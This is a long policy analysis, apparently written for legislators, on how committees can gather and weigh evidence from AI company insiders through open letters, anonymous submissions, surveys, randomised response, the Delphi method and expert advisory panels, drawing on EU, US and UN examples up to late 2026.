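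Shares that a former employee still holds usually discourage criticism of the company, because the witness loses money if the criticism succeeds. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher who holds $700,000 of its equity and says it is overvalued. His view is more credible because he would presumably be better off if everyone thought the opposite. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose public resignation drew worldwide attention in September 2026, left two months before any of his equity vested. He told Curi that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. A former employee who held as much equity as the OpenAI researcher and praised the company would deserve more suspicion than either man.

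The hardest bias to correct comes from who chooses to leave. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and 30 of them put the risk of a serious accident at 20% while the other 70 put it at 4%. Suppose also that 15 of the 30 resign, but only 7 of the 70 do.

| Group | Say 20% | Say 4% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers before anyone leaves | 30 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Those who leave | 15 | 7 | 14.9% |
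| Those who stay | 15 | 63 | 7.1% |

A committee will overestimate how worried the researchers were if it hears only from those who left, and underestimate it if it hears only from those who stayed. An oath would make no difference, because everyone in the example is sincere. The distortion would be worse in practice, because the most worried former employees are the most likely to volunteer as witnesses, while the company chooses its calmest employees to represent it.

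Sometimes too many people leave for the departures to be explained by a few pessimists. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The count was his own, and people leave for many reasons, including better pay. A committee could ask the company how many left and then interview a random sample of them.

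Selection distorts forecasts much more than it distorts facts. A security hole reported by one worried engineer is just as real if 99 calm colleagues never noticed it. When a former insider offers a forecast, members could ask which respected colleague disagreed most strongly and what that person would say. They could then invite the colleague, who may still work at the company and, if so, would need protection from retaliation that a former employee no longer needs.

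## Anonymous evidence: open letters, surveys and confidential submissions

A researcher who still works at an AI company is safest if the company never learns who spoke. Laws against retaliation protect less than they seem to because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her coworkers cannot tell which account is true, and some will keep their names off anything they say.

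### Two letters from AI company staff

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let staff raise such concerns in public if they protected trade secrets. They also asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with each company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. They argued that staff who had no such channel, or who had tried it without success, should be able to publish confidential information about risks without punishment.

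Seven of the letter's signers gave their names and six did not. All four current OpenAI employees were anonymous, and the five named signers from OpenAI had already left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to give his name. The letter lists each anonymous signer's company and whether they still worked there, but doesn't explain how anyone checked this. Three well-known AI scientists endorsed the letter, which gave it authority but did not confirm who the six were.

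*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was much larger, with 1,134 signers on 28 July, its first day, and more than 1,300 by September. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier*, posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), preserves a copy of the first day's list, which has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones with entries such as "Anonymous — Meta". Readers cannot check the anonymous entries and have to trust the organisers. The organisers knew the identity of at least one signer whose name they left out. An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" is listed under that name but, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported signing with a real name and said the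 organisers had preferred the pseudonym.

Organisers can verify signers by sending a code to their work email addresses, but the employer may see the message. Asking for a photograph of a staff badge avoids this, but leaves the organisers with a file of names that someone could steal or demand in a lawsuit. In February 2026 more than 450 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the US defence secretary. Engadget reported that all the signers were verified as current employees, and that the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group.

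About half of the signers hid their names in 2024 and again in February 2026, but only 24% did in July. Signing was probably less frightening that time. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the July statement, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it.

### What legislators could learn from the signatures

A signature shows that someone accepts the text, and the July text was mild enough for people with very different beliefs to accept. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know "whether or when" slowing down might be necessary. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, thought its phrase about addressing "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous so that more people would sign. Nate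 Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that readers would think of recent security breaches, while many signers had the end of humanity in mind.

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was one of the signers. Nothing in his entry suggested that about six weeks later he would resign and warn that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026).

The number of signers is also hard to interpret. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. The last figure is rough because the Google signers included people outside DeepMind. The other 90% or more at each company may have disagreed, been too afraid to sign or never seen the letter. Recruiters and sales staff signed as well as scientists, so not every signer was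 an expert.

Legislators have made limited use of either letter. The 2024 signers addressed companies, but they also complained that whistleblower laws don't cover dangers that break no law, a gap the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill. Senators introduced that bill 11 months later, though this doesn't prove that the letter led to it. Two of the named signers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, later testified to Senate subcommittees. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Senators can ask a named witness how he reached such a figure, but they couldn't call the six anonymous signers, who gave no figures, to testify.

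In September 2026, five state legislators called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development" (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They took the phrase from the July letter without citing it. The legislators wanted the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, while the letter's signers had asked the federal government to help build tools for later use.

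Campaigners have stretched the letter further, using it to promote a bill it does not mention. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* cites the letter while urging voters to phone Congress about the House bill, which would let the government order a dangerous AI system to slow down or shut down. The sponsors introduced the bill five days before the letter appeared, according to the Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A committee would have to ask the signers to find out how many of them supported the bill.

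### How a committee can accept a hidden witness

Under UK Parliament rules, people who send written evidence to a committee can ask it to publish the evidence without their name, or to read it in confidence and not publish it. The committee decides whether to agree, and its staff still need to know who sent the evidence. Parliamentary privilege generally stops courts from using evidence to a committee against the person who gave it, and an 1892 act makes it an offence to punish someone for giving it.

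US committees rely more on informal practice. Staff take private calls, meet people away from the Capitol and accept documents after agreeing not to reveal the source. Freedom of information law does not cover Congress, and the Constitution largely protects members and their aides from having to answer in court for their legislative work. But a promise from staff doesn't bind the whole committee, and a later chair may decide not to keep it. Since 2019 the House has also had a whistleblower ombuds office, which trains members' staff to work with whistleblowers but does not investigate their claims.

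A witness who distrusts the committee can go through a lawyer. The lawyer checks the person's contract and staff badge, tells the committee that the client works on a particular company's safety tests, and relays questions and answers. An ombudsman or inspector general can do the same job with more authority.

| Arrangement | Who knows the name | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence published without a name | Committee and staff | Quote it and ask follow-up questions |
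| Confidential evidence | Committee and staff | Ask follow-up questions, but not quote it |
| Statement through a lawyer or ombudsman | The intermediary | Quote it if the witness agrees, and send questions |
| Unsigned tip | Nobody | Look for other evidence |

The main objection is that nobody can cross-examine an anonymous witness. Congress faced this problem in 2019, after an unnamed intelligence official complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies knew who the official was and found the complaint credible. The official's lawyers offered written answers, under oath, to questions from Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee, but the Republicans wanted to question the official in person. This was reasonable, because a questioner can interrupt a witness who evades a question in person but not one who does so in writing.

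The committee's Democratic majority then heard named witnesses with direct knowledge of the same events, and said it no longer needed the official. By then some politicians and news sites were circulating a name they said was the official's. The committee had still learned from the complaint whom to call and which records to request, and finding such leads is the safest use of anonymous testimony. If an unnamed engineer reports that a model failed a test in March, the committee can subpoena the test report, but it can't check a forecast by the engineer this way.

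### How small teams give people away

Anonymous authors can accidentally include details that narrow down who they are. Suppose a submission describes safety tests from the inside at a company with 5,000 employees, 60 of whom work on those tests. The author mentions joining before 2024, which leaves 15 people, and describes an argument at a meeting that only four of the 15 attended. If one of the four has publicly defended the company, a manager can narrow the list to the other three.

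Vaguer clues can also identify someone when combined. A clue that fits half the staff, such as British spelling, halves the list of candidates, and 12 unrelated clues like this would reduce 5,000 people to about one. Colleagues can also expose someone by giving their own names. If seven members of a team of eight sign a letter by name and the eighth signature reads "Anonymous", everyone in the team knows whose it is. Listing only the employer protects a signer at Google much better than one at a small start-up.

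The signers of the 2024 letter described types of danger but no particular test, product or meeting, an omission Platformer raised in its headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Contracts gave the signers one reason to be vague. The anonymous signers had another, because details that would let a committee check a claim often also identify its author.

Committee staff can reduce this conflict by asking the witness how many people know each fact. If 40 employees know that the test failed, staff can publish that safely, but they should leave out a remark that only four people heard. If staff follow up by demanding the report of 14 March, the company will learn that someone has talked about it, so it is better to ask for all the test reports from that spring.

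### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey lets people give their views anonymously as part of a larger group and, unlike a letter, records the views of those who disagree. AI Impacts, a research project, has run the best-known surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. According to Fortune, the typical respondent in 2022 gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The survey had 738 respondents, about 17% of those invited.

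The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, a response rate of about 15%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Wording had a much larger effect on their forecasts of automation. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give even odds that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two questions are so similar that the gap is a reason to distrust any single date from a survey.

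Low response rates seriously weaken survey evidence. Suppose 15% of those invited replied, and 45% of them put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if all those who didn't reply put the risk below 10%, to 92%, if they all put it at 10% or more. The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. With a 60% response rate, the range would be 27% to 67%.

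These surveys also covered published researchers in general, most of whom do not work at a frontier lab. Answers can differ widely depending on where respondents work. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 US-based AI experts, about 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

Surveys of lab staff are rarer. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research groups, and 44 replied. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that AI systems pursuing the wrong goals would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. Bensinger had chosen people who worked on this risk, so their answers can't be taken to represent the labs as a whole.

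All these answers also predate the AI agents of 2026. A committee could commission a better survey by getting a staff list from each company, by agreement or subpoena, and having an independent pollster draw a random sample of technical staff. The pollster should write to them at their private addresses and publish no result for a group of fewer than, say, 20.

### Hiding each answer with a coin

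Some employees won't trust even an independent pollster. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them by making each answer ambiguous. Suppose a pollster asks 100 lab employees, "Do you put the chance of a serious accident in the next five years above 10%?" In a common version, each employee tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully.

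If 65 people say "yes", the pollster expects that about 50 of them were following the coin. The other 15 came from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. As a formula:

(0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30

The coin also adds error. The standard error of the 65% figure is the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 100, or about 4.8 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 doubles it to 9.5 points, so a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 30% estimate, runs from roughly 11% to 49%. A direct survey in which 30 of 100 people said "yes" would give an interval of 21% to 39%. The table compares the two methods for groups of different sizes, treating each group as a random sample of a larger workforce.

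| People answering | Direct survey | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% to 58% | 0% to 89% |
| 100 | 21% to 39% | 11% to 49% |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | 24% to 36% |

The pollster would need about 433 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 100. The method is almost useless for a team of ten, where people are easiest to identify and most need the protection.

An employer who got hold of the answers would learn little from a "yes". It would raise the employer's estimate of the chance that a given employee is worried from 30% to 46%, because 30 of the 65 people who said "yes" are worried. A "no" would reveal that the employee isn't worried, because only someone who got tails and disagreed would say it. The pollster should therefore word the question so that "yes" is the answer that could get an employee into trouble.

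The direct survey is better only if people answer it honestly. If ten of the 30 worried employees lie, the result will be 20%, with an interval of 12% to 28% that excludes the true figure of 30%. But randomised response also depends on people following the coin's instruction. If ten of the 50 who get heads can't bring themselves to say "yes", the number of "yes" answers falls to 55 and the estimate drops from 30% to 10%.

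Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues reported in 2018 that randomised response could produce lower estimates than direct questions, because innocent people did not want to look guilty. A 2005 review by Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues was more favourable. In studies where researchers knew the true answers, 38% of answers under randomised response were wrong, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews. That is a small gain for so much lost precision. A committee would do better with a direct survey by a pollster whom staff trust, and should keep randomised response for large groups who would not trust any pollster.

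### The Delphi method

Surveys collect opinions but don't let experts learn from one another. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts do this without a meeting, where a famous or forceful person might dominate.

1. An organiser sends the same questions to each expert, who replies privately with estimates and reasons.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the main reasons, without names.
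3. The experts revise their estimates or explain why they haven't.
4. After two or more further rounds, the organiser reports the median and the range.

In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and those in the fifth round from 167 to 360. Nobody could tell whether the answers had become more accurate or had only converged.

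Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists forecasting AI accidents.

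The pull towards conformity is well documented. In a 1971 study of goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant gave participants false feedback on an item they had rated below average. The participants then rated it well above average. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review concluded that Delphi produces consensus mainly through group pressure. Feedback that includes reasons seems to help. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

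Suppose ten lab scientists take part, seven of whom put the risk of a serious accident at 4% and three at 20%. In the second round, the three see that they are outnumbered and lower their estimates to 8%. The median is 4% both times, but a committee that saw only the final round would think the experts nearly agreed. The organiser should therefore publish the first-round estimates as well, with the reasons people gave for changing theirs.

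Experts don't always reach agreement, even after long discussion. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and experienced forecasters exchange arguments for months about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median ended at 3% and the forecasters' at 0.38%. When experts disagree like this, the committee should ask each side for its reasons, because averaging the two groups' estimates would produce a figure that represents almost nobody's view.

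### Motives and organised campaigns

Anonymity hides a witness's interests as well as their name. Someone who writes an unsigned warning may own shares in a rival or want revenge on a manager. In a survey, these interests matter less if they differ from person to person, but most staff at one company have the same stake in its success. An intermediary who knows a witness's name can ask about shares, funding and job offers, then report the answers to the committee in broad terms. Even broad answers may identify someone on a small team, so the committee may have to choose between knowing the witness's interests and hearing the evidence.

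Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the language of the July 2026 letter. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, found such agreement among bitter rivals striking, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatures may all be sincere, but staff who sign a statement that their employer helped to write are not testifying against its interests. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter criticised their industry without a company's approval, so their letter is better evidence of sincerity, though it shows the views of far fewer people.

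Collective reporting can also be useful. The nonprofit Psst helps whistleblowers come forward together, anonymously if they need to. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which works with Psst, quotes a Boeing employee who thought that contact with colleagues might have revealed company-wide problems earlier. Reports from five engineers who noticed the same fault separately are much stronger evidence than one person's account signed by five engineers. Committee staff should therefore ask each whistleblower what they noticed before they spoke to the others.

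Campaigns can do far more damage when nobody checks identities. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. The same campaign also sent Congress over half a million fake letters. A committee can guard against this by confirming that each author exists and counting identical submissions as one argument. Surveying a random sample gives more protection, because organisers can urge people to answer but cannot choose who receives the questions.

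## Expert advisory panels: who sits on them and how they record disagreement

Surveys give legislators a spread of opinions but don't resolve the differences. Members of an advisory committee, a standing or temporary group of outside experts, can argue over the evidence for months before they publish. Legislators then usually see only the text that the members agreed on, so they need to know who served on the committee and how it handled the views it didn't adopt.

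### The European Commission's expert group, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and advise on policy and investment. Counts of industry's share of the seats differ. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 people from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM among 52 members (44%), or 26 with lobby groups included (50%). EUobserver, in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), counted 26 business representatives among 56 members (46%). It also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Counting those nine as industry would raise the share to about 63%.

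The highest figure is the least fair, because a university's grant from Google may have nothing to do with a particular professor. Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher in the group, ran a research lab funded by Google and Microsoft, and said his funders had no influence on his work. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto told EUobserver that money does not necessarily change anyone's mind, but critics of the industry are less likely to apply for jobs it funds.

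The Commission defended the group as multidisciplinary and said it had few ethicists because its work was not only about ethics. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who directed the lobby group DigitalEurope and sat on the panel, called it "very diverse". The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest.

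The best-known dispute was about "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group assigned the drafting to Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, they proposed limits on citizen scoring, automated facial recognition, research on autonomous weapons and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

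According to Metzinger, industry members then said of the word "non-negotiable" that "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove it. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

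This account comes mainly from members who lost the argument. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on it to Klöver and Fanta. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger himself called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but still the best in the world. The same group still recommended prohibiting the mass scoring of individuals in June 2019, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition.

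Industry members had threatened to leave, and two academics did too. Floridi and Virginia Dignum said they would withdraw if the group kept a section that Metzinger and others had written on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control. The group cut the section to a footnote saying that some members thought such risks possible while "many others" considered them unrealistic.

Readers could at least tell from the footnote that the group had split, though not how many members were on each side. The footnote also presented the disagreement as a dispute about the facts, when it was at least partly about how much attention an unlikely catastrophe deserves, which is a value judgement. Metzinger agreed that these scenarios were very unlikely but thought the group should not ignore them.

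Even the text that survived had limited influence. The Commission built only five of the group's seven main requirements into the AI law it proposed in 2021. Two ethicists from the group had already complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote its 2020 policy paper, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

### The US Federal Advisory Committee Act

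The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most outside groups that advise the president or federal agencies, but not panels that Congress sets up to advise itself. Each committee needs a written charter, which normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it. Agencies have to announce meetings in advance, keep minutes, and let the public attend unless they have a specific reason to close a meeting, such as national security. Subcommittees that report only to the main committee can usually meet in private, so much of the drafting may happen there.

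The law also requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, but nobody has defined this precisely. In 1989 a consumer group lost a case about a food safety committee that had no consumer advocates. The three appeals judges each wrote a separate opinion, and they disagreed about whether a court could decide if a committee was fairly balanced.

Panel members can serve as representatives or as individual experts. A representative speaks for an interest group, such as a trade association or a union, and may be as partisan as that group. Someone appointed for their own expertise usually becomes a "special government employee", who must give the government independent judgement and report financial interests, normally in confidence. A criminal statute bars these experts from working on particular matters that would directly affect their own finances or their employer's. The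 agency can grant a waiver if its need for the expert's help outweighs the conflict of interest.

An agency could appoint the same AI company scientist as either a representative or an individual expert. As a representative, the scientist would skip the ethics review, and readers should treat the advice as the company's. As an individual expert, the scientist would need a waiver for some subjects, and readers could expect personal judgement. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies had mixed up the roles, appointing people as representatives when they wanted their expertise, and so had never checked them for conflicts of interest.

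### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Thirteen of its 22 members were company chief executives, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang. Six came from universities, think tanks and civil society groups, and three were public officials.

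Critics objected that companies selling AI would be advising the government on how to make it safe. There was a case for including them, since they would have to carry out much of the advice. Three of the 13 chief executives also ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor, which mainly use AI in other businesses. But under the 1972 law's categories, a chief executive is clearly a representative, while the name "safety and security board" suggests a group of independent experts.

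President Biden's executive order had created the board under a statute that lets the homeland security secretary exempt advisory committees from the 1972 law. The public therefore had no guarantee of open meetings or balanced membership.

In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted about nine months.

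### Three newer panels

The table compares three later bodies that legislators can draw on.

| | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Its chair and the governments that back it | The Commission, after an open call | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list |
| Whom the rules exclude | No known ban on industry ties | Current employees and contractors of AI providers | UN staff |
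| Who controls the text | The writers, with the chair ultimately responsible | Not specified in the founding regulation | The panel |
| How dissent appears | The text describes disputes without naming the two sides | No rule in the founding regulation | A disclaimer about "broad consensus" |
| Published by early December 2026 | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026 | No opinions listed | A preliminary report |

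The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that 96 experts worked on the first full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Governments' nominees and companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content.

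The 2025 edition was open about disagreement. It reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. A legislator would also want to know how many experts held each view, and how many of them worked for AI companies.

The EU's panel is closer to a regulator. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also send the office formal alerts about dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts, at least four fifths of them from the EU or three associated countries. Experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

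The ban covers only current ties. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked candidates to declare jobs, consultancy and research support from the previous five years, but these did not automatically disqualify them. The Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The regulation is less clear about experts who have no contract with an AI company themselves but whose employer does.

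Unlike in 2018, the declarations are public, but the founding regulation includes no procedure for minority opinions. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, so the panel could not send one even if 30 members believed that a model was dangerous. The AI Office might never learn whether a proposed alert had failed by one vote or by 28. The regulation also lets the panel adopt a "silence procedure", under which a proposal normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline, so a member who was too busy to reply could count as agreeing.

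The European Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026. They held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of AI models, and met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's official page, updated on 5 November, lists no published opinions. The panel may still have given advice by then, because the Commission can withhold opinions that contain trade secrets.

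The UN's panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, so no company can hold more than 5% of the seats. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures current, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish them. The resolution excludes only UN employees, so Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce could join, though the EU's rules would have barred both.

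The UN General Assembly approved the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The US delegation complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, according to the Inquirer. Ukraine, which abstained, was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

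A United Nations panel wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about three months. UN staff helped with drafting and editing but answered to the panel on the substance, and the UN had no power to approve the findings. The report carries a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This lets the 40 members publish quickly, but any of them can later disown an awkward sentence, and readers cannot tell which sentences were contested.

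The report is more helpful about what the panel could not settle, listing seven subjects on which the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much it helps people outside governments make biological weapons. The panel plans short briefs on particular subjects and expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

These three bodies are less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel. He also signed the 2023 pause letter. He is an obvious choice for all three, but if they reach the same conclusion, legislators should not count it as three separate findings.

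### What a panel loses by excluding industry

People who work at frontier labs see models months before anyone else and know which tests their company ran and which it skipped. A panel that excludes all of them may have to rely on published papers. Former employees help, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date. The United Nations report cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow about elevenfold during an EU panel member's two-year term.

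The EU's panel has a partial substitute for insiders. If a third of the members agree, the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and can refuse. If it agrees, the documents go only to the lead expert and the experts assigned to help. The documents could give the panel better evidence than a company scientist's word, but its members have to know what to ask for, and an insider is often the person who could tell them.

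A panel can get help from industry experts without giving them a vote. On many of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, an industry representative can join the discussion but not vote on whether a drug is safe. Similarly, panel members at Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment commented on drafts they did not control.

In Brussels, the industry members got their way on the red lines by threatening to leave rather than by outvoting anyone, so taking away their votes would not by itself have saved the red lines. The threat worked because the Commission wanted their names on the guidelines. Non-voting advisers have less leverage, since the panel can publish its own text without them. They can still mislead by choosing what to mention, so the panel should ask them for documents as well as opinions and publish their written comments with its replies.

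The EU has put most industry representatives in a body separate from its scientific panel. This Advisory Forum has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The separation keeps companies away from the scientists' drafting, but a forum of 174 people is a poor place to explain why a particular safety test failed. Hearings seem a better way to question a company's engineers. The scientific panel can hold one with outsiders if at least three members ask for it, and it has to publish the conclusions.

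### Signed minority statements

A panel can also let dissenting members write and sign their own statements. Britain's Warnock committee did this in 1984, when it advised the government on fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Two of its 16 members signed a dissent on surrogacy. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos specially for research. Members of Parliament could see that the committee was nearly united on surrogacy but had split nine to seven on creating embryos for research. In 1990 Parliament passed a law allowing embryo research up to 14 days, as the majority had recommended.

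With a similar rule, Metzinger could have published the proposed red lines with the names of everyone who supported them. Legislators would have seen how many members supported them and how many of those worked for companies. The rule would also have weakened the threats to resign, because the chair could have told anyone who objected to a passage to write a dissent. Some members might have left anyway, but they would have found it harder to say that the group had ignored them.

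Signed dissent has drawbacks. An expert whose employer dislikes the minority view may be afraid to sign it, so the panel would also need to publish an anonymous vote count to record that expert's disagreement. Members may also stop looking for common ground if they can always write separately. A dozen separate statements from a panel of 60 would leave legislators about as uncertain as they were before.

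A panel can limit this by allowing each statement a page or two and requiring its signers to name the passage they dispute, give their evidence, and explain what result would change their minds. Members could still fight over the main text, but legislators would get the strongest objection with it and could call a signer to testify.

### Separate panels for facts and ethics

A company scientist may know better than anyone whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but has no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. One panel that includes industry experts could therefore answer the technical question, and a second panel without them could judge how much risk is acceptable.

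The European Commission already gets advice from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, as well as from the scientific panel. The group's work on AI appeared in November 2026 as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*.

The dispute over long-term risks shows how the division could help. A technical panel would have had to say how likely such a catastrophe was, and its members might have found that they roughly agreed. An ethics panel could then have debated whether a very small chance of an enormous harm belonged in the guidelines. Separate panels would have made it harder to present a value judgement as a technical finding, as the footnote did.

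Technical work involves many value judgements. Suppose a safety test scores each model on how much it helps a novice make a weapon. If the technical panel calls a model dangerous only when it scores above 50, it may miss some dangerous models, but lowering the threshold to 30 will flag some harmless ones. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, so a technical panel that sets it alone has already made part of the ethical decision.

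The two panels would therefore have to work in turns. The ethics panel, or the legislature itself, would first say which harms it wanted to know about and which errors worried it most. The technical panel would then report results for several thresholds. This takes longer than using a single panel, so a legislature in a hurry may prefer one mixed panel that marks each conclusion as a finding, a forecast or a value judgement.

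### The proposal to build consensus at NeurIPS

All these panels are small, and somebody has to pick the members. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University proposed using NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, as a much larger forum. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024. Writing before the UN created its panel, Bommasani argued that the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence well, but that no institution helps AI researchers work out what they agree on.

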